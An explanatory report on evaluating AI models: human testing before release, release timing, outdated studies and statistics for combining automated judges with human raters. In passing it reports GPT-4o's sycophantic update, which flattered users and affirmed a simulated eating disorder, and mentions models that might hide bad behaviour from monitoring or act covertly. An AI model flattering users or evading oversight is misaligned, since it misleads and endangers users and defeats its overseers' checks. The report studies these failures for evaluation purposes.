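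Human tests that fit the release schedule tend to be small. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether general biologists using the model could match plant specialists. Three generalists and two plant specialists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, but with five teams, only a very large difference would have been clear.

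### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human testers may also notice a problem without stopping the release, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

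OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

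| Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The experts did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their unease was enough reason to hold back an update that had done well on everything else. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

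The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A longer user trial might not have helped, because more votes can't correct for users' shared liking for flattery. Longer expert testing might have helped if someone had turned the vague unease into a specific question, such as whether the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong. Raters could have compared the old and new versions on that question within days.

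OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. Other changes included giving hands-on testing more weight, sometimes letting volunteers try a model early, and announcing even subtle updates.

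### New versions under an old name

The April update kept the name GPT-4o, as other updates had. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. A human evaluation of "GPT-4o" from that year is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers recorded the version or at least the date.

One name can also refer to two versions at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept the July version. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version did significantly worse than the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in bad replies during trials with users, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. As with GPT-4o, the user trial gave a more favorable result than another source of evidence, but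 this time OpenAI had measured the specific problem and disclosed the conflict on release day.

Fable 5 sometimes did not answer at all under its own name. When Anthropic's filters flagged a request as risky, they could pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Suppose Fable wins 70% of comparisons, Opus wins 50%, and the filters reroute a tenth of the prompts. The measured win rate is:

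0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%

If Anthropic loosened the filters, the win rate would rise by up to two points without any change to either model.

Published scores can change after a release too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A reader who compares two system cards may therefore find different scores under the same model name.

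### Whether releases should wait for human testing

The case for making developers wait is strongest when a failure can't be undone. If a model helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model the next day doesn't repair the damage. A minimum testing period would also give outside evaluators time to check late changes, such as the final safeguards for GPT-5.5. Without a rule, developers that wait may lose customers to competitors that release sooner.

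Developers sometimes hold back a release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of that model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The main drawback is that people get useful improvements later. A wait of 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, doesn't have to reduce the number of releases, since the developer can train the next model in the meantime. But with a new model every 68 days, users would spend about 41% of the time on an older model while its finished successor was still in testing. A rule that covered every change would also delay safety fixes. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the GPT-4o update within days if the replacement had needed a month of testing, so the rule should exempt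 a return to an earlier, tested version.

A staged rollout is the usual alternative. Suppose a product generates 100 million replies a day, and a new model causes serious harm in one of every 10,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause 10,000 failures a day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about 100. The developer can then look for failures before expanding access. OpenAI continued testing the GPT-5.6 models during a preview period and planned to keep running automated searches for jailbreaks after the full release.

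A staged rollout helps only if the developer can recognise the failures. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the result made it more confident in a bad release. Monitoring revealed the problem, sycophancy, within two days, but by then the update had reached everyone. Sycophancy was unusually easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations. A failure confined to one language or one medical question might go unreported for months.

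A longer testing period can't settle every question either. METR expects that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from a developer's monitoring, and notes that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

The best rule probably depends on the potential harm. Delaying a release makes sense for new capabilities that could cause irreversible damage, especially when outsiders have a specific test to run. For changes in tone or helpfulness, a staged rollout is usually enough, as long as human testers can stop it when they notice a problem.

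### Which earlier results can carry over

Developers can't repeat every human test for every update. Anthropic may skip its most demanding studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people complete a dangerous task, if the new model doesn't improve on earlier ones. OpenAI gave the August GPT-5.6 models the same risk ratings as the earlier versions, but only after rerunning its automated capability tests.

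How much of an earlier evaluation remains valid depends on what it measured:

| Earlier result | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- |
| Rubrics, trained raters and scores for human work | Yes, while the tasks and standards stay the same |
| A dangerous ability in the old model | Usually, as a reason to keep the safeguards |
| No dangerous ability in the old model | Only if the new model is no more capable |
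| No serious failures in a large sample | No, unless the changes could not have affected them |
| Tone, sycophancy and users' preferences | No, because small training changes can alter them |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No, if the model or its safeguards changed |

It is safer for a developer to assume that a dangerous ability remains than that it is still absent, because wrongly assuming the first leaves users with unnecessary restrictions, while wrongly assuming the second means releasing a dangerous model without protection.

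A developer can reuse an earlier argument for a new model while checking whether it still holds, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had argued in August that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 then did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on one test of this ability, so Anthropic re-examined the claim. It concluded that the claim still held, partly because it now used a stronger model to monitor for such behaviour. It also said that its evidence on alignment was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less.

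When an update is small, a developer can limit human testing to the replies that changed. Suppose the old version gave unacceptable replies 5% of the time, and a new system prompt changes the substance of 2% of replies. Even if every changed reply is unacceptable, the new rate can't exceed 7%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, raters would need to judge only about 20 changed replies. This works for common failures but not for rare ones, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise to about 1 in 50 if 2% of replies changed. Somebody also has to decide which replies changed in substance, because a model may word the same answer differently each time.

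For a larger update, raters can compare the old and new versions directly. If the two are equally good, about 620 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of showing, at the usual one-sided 5% level, that the new version's win rate is above 45%. At two minutes each, that takes 21 rater hours, which a trained panel could finish in a day. The sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have passed this test because users liked it, so raters should also answer direct questions about behaviours that could cause harm.

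## Published studies of models already replaced

Outside researchers usually start testing a model after its release, and their results can take more than a year to appear. In late 2024, a team led by the University of Oxford gave volunteers medical scenarios and asked them to use a chatbot to work out what was wrong and what to do next. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 9 February 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. By then GPT-4o, the newest of the three models tested, was 21 months old, and ChatGPT's main model was GPT-5.2.

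Four bibliometric studies from 2026, which examine the research literature instead of testing models, suggest that such delays are common.

### How old the tested models are

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. The newest identifiable model in each had been released a median of 474 days before the study was published. At the recent pace of one leading Claude model every 68 days, a developer would release about seven models in that time.

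| Year of publication | Publications | Median model age | Published after a successor's release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The last column covers publications whose model has an identifiable successor, a newer model in the same developer's line. The successor isn't necessarily better at the task, and the older model may still be in use. The median age fell slightly in 2026 while the share with a successor kept rising, presumably because developers now release models faster. In a tenth of the 2026 publications, the model tested was at least 1,295 days (about three and a half years) old.

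The main weakness is the sample. Almost all the publications from 2023 and 2024 come from four earlier reviews, while almost all those from 2026 come from database searches, so part of the trend could reflect where Gabashvili looked. The 2023 figure is also low partly because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which left little time for models to age.

Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) found models of similar age in 5,343 medical papers. Gabashvili reports that their median age was 14.2 months and that a newer release was available for 94% of the papers. The health papers in Gabashvili's own sample have the same median. The two samples probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate. Kim and colleagues counted only papers that name a specific model, and papers that just say "ChatGPT" may differ.

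A third study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), tracked the trend in medicine by quarter, using 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It measured the lag between the latest release of the newest model family named in each record and the record's publication. The average lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026.

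Some of that growth is automatic, since a model family that gets no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of families as in 2023, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329, so the switch to newer models offset a little over half of the ageing:

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

The researchers could calculate the lag for only half of the records, because they searched titles and abstracts for model names. They also assumed that a paper on "GPT-4" used the newest GPT-4 release available when the paper appeared. Many papers must have used an older release, so the true lag is probably longer.

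### How far behind the best model

Age is a crude measure of how outdated a study is. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day, but Opus was clearly stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, therefore used Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = score of the best public model at the time of the test − score of the best model tested

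One study used a language model to find 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, then checked how much other assumptions would change the result:

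| Date of testing | Median gap |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 points |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 points |

Papers that state their test date may be more careful in other ways, including in their choice of model. But the assumed gap of 180 days between testing and publication is also too short. The researchers chose it because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication, which leaves no time for analysing results and writing the paper. For the Oxford study, it would put the testing in August 2025 and compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, which didn't exist when the volunteers took part.

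If the typical delay is closer to a year, researchers were only about four points behind when they ran their tests, and the other 11 points of the gap on publication day arose while they analysed the results, wrote the paper and waited for publication. The headline figure would then overstate how far behind researchers were during testing, but the gap for readers would be the same. The growth of the gap is more certain than its size, because the gap grew under every assumption about dates.

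Researchers also choose weaker models when stronger ones are available. In 4,014 papers, the same family already had a better model, released within 90 days of the tested one. The most common case was testing GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was still GPT-3.5 or an older model. Most of these papers mention only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor took to mean GPT-3.5, so some may have used a newer model.

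### How much of the delay comes from human judgement

If human raters were the main reason studies test models already replaced, studies that use them should test much older models than automated studies do. Gabashvili measured model age when a journal received the manuscript or the researchers posted a preprint (a version made public before peer review). The median was 314.5 days for human assessment and 261 days for automated assessment.

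The difference of 53.5 days could be due to chance. After adjustment for year, field, model and other factors, the models in human assessments were 16% older, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% younger to 69% older. The comparison includes only 60 human assessments, and 410 of the 688 publications remained unclassified. The adjustment may also hide part of a real effect. A model's age is the publication date minus its release date, so its age can't differ by more than a year between two studies published in the same year, however long each study took.

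The same comparison at the date of publication was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Papers with human raters may spend longer in peer review, but the size of the difference is unclear because Gabashvili reports only the p-value.

Judging takes too little time to explain most of the delay, whatever the exact figure. In the journal articles with known submission dates, the median age of the models was 299 days at submission, and the articles took another 137 days to appear. The nine-week evaluation in the earlier example, with 3,000 comparisons of an hour each, would account for about a fifth of the 299 days. The rest includes the time before researchers adopted the model, ethical approval, analysis, writing and rejections by other journals. Formatting adds little, with a median of 14 hours per manuscript in a survey that Gabashvili cites.

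Of the 494 articles published after the release of a successor to the model they studied, the journal received 398 (81%) after that release, so faster peer review would not have got them published before the model was replaced.

Randomised trials have a longer lag than other medical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. They attribute the difference to the choice of model. Of the 58 trials that named a datable model, 36 (62%) tested a family with no new release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. The 22 trials of newer families had no extra lag, and they conclude that slow research is not the main reason trials are out of date.

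That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A team that began a trial of ChatGPT in early 2023 was testing a current product. If the trial took two years, slow research would be the reason it appeared in the data as a study of a discontinued model family. Half of the 22 other trials tested GPT-4, and the method treats each as having used the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, so a slow trial would look more up to date than it was. The researchers acknowledge that there are too few trials to rule out an effect of research time.

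### The Oxford study and its critics

The Oxford team compared how well models handled medical scenarios alone with how well people handled them with a model's help. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out. The researchers first gave each full scenario to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Then they randomly assigned almost 1,300 people to use either one of these models or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine.

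| | Correct condition | Correct next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model | 34% | 44% |
| Difference | 61 points | 12 points |

People without a chatbot identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than chatbot users, according to Science News. Chatbot users were no better than the others at choosing the next step.

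*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star, says that in about half of the conversations, the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important details. One person mentioned severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the same bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. It told the one who reported a sudden "worst headache ever" to seek emergency care, but told the one who reported a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room.

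Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that the study used only three models, all outdated. OpenAI told the *Times* that its current models answer health questions significantly better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford, raised a different limitation, that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented illness than about their own.

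Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, replied that the models already had enough medical knowledge in 2024 and that "the problem was interaction with people". This defends the result well for diagnosis, since a model that is right 95% of the time can't improve much. The defence is weaker for the next step, which matters more for safety, because the models were wrong 44% of the time even with the full scenario, and interaction with people lowered their accuracy by only another 12 points.

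Suppose a newer model chose the right next step 90% of the time on its own. People using it would be right 78% of the time if they still lost 12 points, or 71% if they kept the same share of the model's accuracy as in the study (44/56, or 79%). Both figures are far above the study's 44%. Models that ask more questions could also reduce the loss, since missing information was a major cause of it. However, OpenAI's figure comes from its own data, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

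The critics are therefore right that the 44% is no longer a reliable guide to current chatbots. They haven't shown that the gap between models alone and models with users has closed, and only another study with people could show that. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) compares such studies with the clinical trials required for new drugs. In the Axios article, Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, makes a broader case for outside research, arguing that without it the only checks on AI systems are the developers' own.

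### Studies that take months of people's time

Some studies require people to work with a model for weeks or months, and participants' habits can change in that time. METR's trial of developer productivity, published in July 2025, recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers for 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Anthropic released Claude 4 before the results came out.

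METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI may well help most with those tasks, in which case the estimates understate the time saved. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could have changed who took part.

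The follow-up shows how a test design can become outdated along with the models. A randomised trial needs people who will accept being assigned to work with or without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool becomes more useful. Higher pay might persuade some people who would otherwise refuse, but those who agree to work without AI for money could differ from those who don't.

Laboratory studies have a different problem, which is that few beginners succeed. The research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biology tasks between June and August 2025. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the first group and five (6.6%) in the second completed the core tasks. People with models did somewhat better on individual steps. A combined analysis estimated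 their chance of success at 1.4 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Active Site published these results in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released three new leading models since the laboratory work ended. The study is somewhat reassuring about how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but it can't rule out that even those models helped substantially. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as each group had. Recruiting and supervising that many people would probably lengthen the study, so the models would be even older when the results appeared.

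### Which findings last

The ranking is the part of a model comparison that goes out of date fastest. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad, a physician, calls a comparison of medical AI tools "already obsolete". *Nature Medicine* published the comparison in June 2026, four months after its last tests. The criticism is fair to the ranking, since developers had probably released newer models by publication. The study can still be useful, though, because anyone with access to its questions and grading method can apply them to newer models.

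Findings about how people judge AI should stay valid longer than findings about the models themselves, because people change more slowly than models. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust self-reported productivity gains from any model. The crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive answers were reading answers from 2023 models, but people's tendency to mistake confidence for accuracy doesn't depend on the model.

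The size of these effects can still change. If a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2% and people miss the same share of errors, a tenth as many answers will contain overlooked errors. People may also become less watchful when errors are rarer. A researcher who wants a finding to last should therefore report the error rate separately from the share of errors that people missed, so that readers can update the error rate without repeating the human study.

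Findings about a model's weaknesses generally go out of date sooner than findings about its abilities, because developers try to fix weaknesses. Papers often obscure this by drawing general conclusions from one model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general, and the odds of such a claim have risen by 23% a year. A finding that GPT-4o gave unsafe advice in late 2024 remains true after the model is replaced, but the broader claim that AI gives unsafe advice may not.

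### Preprints, exact versions and reruns

Preprints are the simplest way to publish sooner. The Oxford team posted one in April 2025, about ten months before the journal article, when GPT-4o was less than a year old. In Gabashvili's data for 2026, the median model age was 228 days for preprints and 569 for journal articles. The two groups contain different studies, and researchers who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models, so preprints don't account for all of that difference. Posting a manuscript on the day of submission would save the typical article the 137 days it spends at the journal, but in four out of five of the overtaken articles, the successor had come out before submission. Readers of preprints also lose the protection of peer review, which matters most for medical advice.

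Researchers can state the exact model version and test date with very little effort. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found such details for only half of the randomised trials, compared with 83% of comparative evaluations. They conclude that half of the trial evidence can't be linked to a definite version. That conclusion is too strong, because they searched only titles and abstracts, and the full papers may give more information. But full papers often have gaps too. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of those testing a model with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and they propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. Better reporting lets readers see how old a result is and lets others repeat the test, though it doesn't make an old result current.

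Researchers could replace the model partway through a long trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable component, so that the trial evaluates a way of working with AI rather than one product. But the combined result would not describe either model. Suppose a trial compares 400 people who use AI with 400 who don't, and researchers replace the model halfway through. If the old model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points and the new one by 15, the trial will show a gain of about 10 points.

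If a trial replaces its model halfway through, researchers can analyse the two halves separately, but with less precision. For success rates around 45%, the margin of error is about 7 points for the whole trial, 10 points for each half, and 14 points for the difference between the halves, so the trial would probably miss a 10-point improvement from one model to the next. It also has to keep assigning people to both groups throughout, or a change in the participants could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Replacing the model makes sense for deciding whether a hospital should adopt AI assistance at all, but much less for deciding which model to buy.

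Rerunning an old test on new models is easy when the test doesn't need participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated a published test of how well models judge the urgency of patients' need for care, using the original prompts. Six recent models answered 60 cases twice each, and 81.8% of the 720 answers were within the accepted range. The score was 3.1 points lower when the cases used patients' language and the models could answer in free text instead of choosing a letter. A rerun therefore has to keep the original format, or a change of format may look like a change in the models. A rerun without participants can't show whether people would follow the advice.

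Repeating the Oxford study would require new volunteers but could reuse the doctors' scenarios and accepted answers. If the original four groups were equal in size, each had about 325 people. The comparison group would also have to be new, because search engines now often show AI-written answers, so testing one new model would take about 650 people. Paying them $15 an hour for half an hour each would cost about $4,900. A sample of this size would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in how often people choose the right next step, and an online platform could probably recruit the volunteers within weeks.

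## How many human judgements automated judges can save

Rerunning an old test on a new model is cheap if a language model judges the outputs. An automated judge can score far more outputs than people could read, but it may be too generous, too harsh, or biased towards particular models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for automated judges because human preferences are slow and costly to collect. Statisticians have since worked out how to combine human and automated judgements so that people judge fewer outputs but still determine the result.

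### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced as a general statistical tool. An automated judge scores every output, and people score a small random sample of the same outputs. The sample reveals how far the judge differs from people on average, and the evaluator corrects the judge's overall score by that amount:

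estimate = judge's average on the other outputs + (people's average in the sample − judge's average in the sample)

Suppose people and a judge both decide whether 400 replies are acceptable:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 276 | 44 | 320 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

The automated judge accepts 80% of the sample and people accept 72%, so the judge overestimates the acceptance rate by eight percentage points. If it accepts 81% of another 10,000 replies, the corrected estimate is 81 − 8 = 73%.

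The same calculation also works as a correction to the human figure. The judge's acceptance rate was one percentage point higher on the other replies than on the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so the human figure rises from 72% to 73%. The judge's tendency to accept too many replies cancels out because it raises both rates. The correction reduces the standard error from 2.2 points with human judgements alone to 1.9.

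*PPI++* (2023) points out that this method can do worse than people alone if the judge's scores are poor, because it adds the judge's noise to the estimate. The solution is to give the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average in the sample)

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's scores. In the example it is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 72.7% with a standard error of 1.8 points. Without the judge, that precision would take about 650 human judgements instead of 400.

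### How the saving depends on correlation

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores for the same outputs. The judge can predict a share ρ² of the variation in people's scores, so human judgements only have to average out the rest. With unlimited automated scores and the best weight:

human judgements needed = (1 − ρ²) × human judgements needed without a judge

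Each human judgement then does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²). For the earlier comparison that needed 784 judgements to detect a five-point edge, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Work done by each human judgement | Human judgements needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 713 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 588 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 149 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this is the best possible saving for yes-or-no scores. No other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples, unless it also uses the content of the prompts. (An unbiased method is one whose errors would average out to zero over many repetitions.)

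Automated judges save fewer human judgements when outputs are scarce. If the judge scores only one extra output for each output that people score, a correlation of 0.9 with human scores makes each human judgement as informative as 1.7 judgements without the judge, compared with 5.3 when outputs are plentiful. This limits the saving on tests like *GDPval*, in which an expert has to write every task.

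To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same method to the difference between their scores on each prompt. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* on six sets of translations from the WMT competitions. With one language-model judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human scores alone. However, in their simulations the usual significance test can give too many false positives when the human sample is small, so they recommend a permutation test for such samples. This test estimates the role of chance by randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

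For pairwise comparisons, the correlation is easy to estimate from agreement. If the models are evenly matched, there are no ties, and the judge's mistakes favour neither model:

ρ = 2 × agreement − 1

*GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which would give it a correlation of 0.32 with their verdicts and save about 10% of the human comparisons. If two experts agree on 71% of pairs, even an ideal judge could save at most 42% of the comparisons, because differences between the pairs explain only 42% of the variation in the experts' verdicts. The other 58% comes from experts disagreeing about the same pair, which a judge can't predict from the outputs.

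### Why high agreement is not enough

When most outputs are good, a judge's rate of agreement with the correct verdicts is a poor guide to how many human judgements it can save. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the correct verdict 95% of the time. But it saves no human judgements, because its scores are the same for right and wrong answers.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, which could reverse the order of two models up to 20 points apart. The best models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would require over 99% agreement for every model.

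Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key. They then simulated stronger versions of Claude by correcting some of its wrong answers, and found that GPT-4's key badly distorted the ranking. Correcting a mistake that Claude shared with GPT-4 lowered Claude's score.

In another test, the answer key was right only 60% of the time, but its mistakes were random and the ranking stayed almost perfect. An inaccurate judge can therefore rank models well if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, but language models often make the same mistakes as one another.

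### When the model is better than its judge

The newest models most need evaluating, but they may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in this case, an automated judge can't reduce the number of human judgements needed by more than half.

The theorem assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample correctly, and that the method is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

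Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdict is right for 880 of them. The judge then makes 120 mistakes and the model makes 100. Each mistake by the judge is a false alarm or a missed error, and the judge either catches or misses each error by the model:

judge's mistakes = false alarms + missed errors

model's errors = caught errors + missed errors

When a judge misses a model's error, both the judge and the model have made a mistake. The judge's other mistakes are false alarms, and the model's other mistakes are the errors the judge catches. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, and at most half of the answers it flags are actually wrong.

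This limits the correlation. Let F be the share of answers the judge flags, E the share that are wrong, and C the share that are both. Then:

ρ² = (C − F×E)² / (F × (1 − F) × E × (1 − E))

C can't exceed F or E. If the correlation is positive, it follows that:

ρ² ≤ (C / F) × (C / E)

C/F is the share of flags that are correct, which is at most 1/2, and C/E is the share of errors caught, which is at most 1. So ρ² is at most 1/2, and an automated judge can at most halve the number of human judgements needed. The algebraic proof by Dorner and colleagues also covers judges whose verdicts correlate negatively with the truth.

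The actual saving is usually smaller. If the judge in the example catches 70 of the 100 errors, it also raises 90 false alarms, and each human judgement is worth only 1.3 judgements made without the judge. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that this multiplier stayed below two even when the best models of 2024 judged slightly weaker models, and exceeded two only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little, but the multiplier still didn't exceed two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

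Crowd workers who stand in for experts face the same limit. If their majority vote is right less often than the model, using that vote can't save more than half of the expert judgements.

### Judges that can save more than half

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each human judgement combined with automated ones is worth at most 2/ε human judgements alone. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the human judgements. This is useful for testing small, cheap models, which many products use, but a developer usually has no stronger model to judge its newest one.

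Some answers are easier to check than to produce. A model may struggle to write a correct program, while a judge can run the program against prepared tests. An expert's rubric can also give the judge knowledge it lacks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that reach verdicts through explicit checking steps. If such checks reduced the judge's 120 mistakes to 20 while the model still made 100, the limit would rise from two to ten. The evaluator would still need a human sample to measure the actual saving, since tests and rubrics can miss errors.

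A judge can be weaker overall than the model it judges but stronger in some subjects. People could then label more answers in the subjects where the judge is weak. However, when Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge two stronger models, it saved less than half of the human judgements in each of the 57 MMLU subjects.

The theorem doesn't determine how many human judgements an automated judge can save in pairwise comparisons, because a model's win rate and a judge's accuracy measure different things. A model may win 48% of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 66%. The theorem's assumption then fails, even though the judge is mediocre. The correlation formula still applies and gives a saving of only about 10%.

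### How well current models judge

Research proposals are a hard test for automated judges because nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

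Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. At 60% agreement, a judge would save about 4% of the human judgements. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the gap between models and people is much clearer than any ranking of the models. The test excludes pairs the researchers were unsure about, and models would probably do no better on those.

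Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. On 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. When both proposals address the same question, models may focus too much on how well each proposal answers it. However, doing well on other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

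Models do much better on some other tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues compared models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgements, and found that the models' reliability varied greatly from one set to another. It depended on which quality the models judged, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The scores are out of date because the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the variation is a good reason to test a judge separately on each task.

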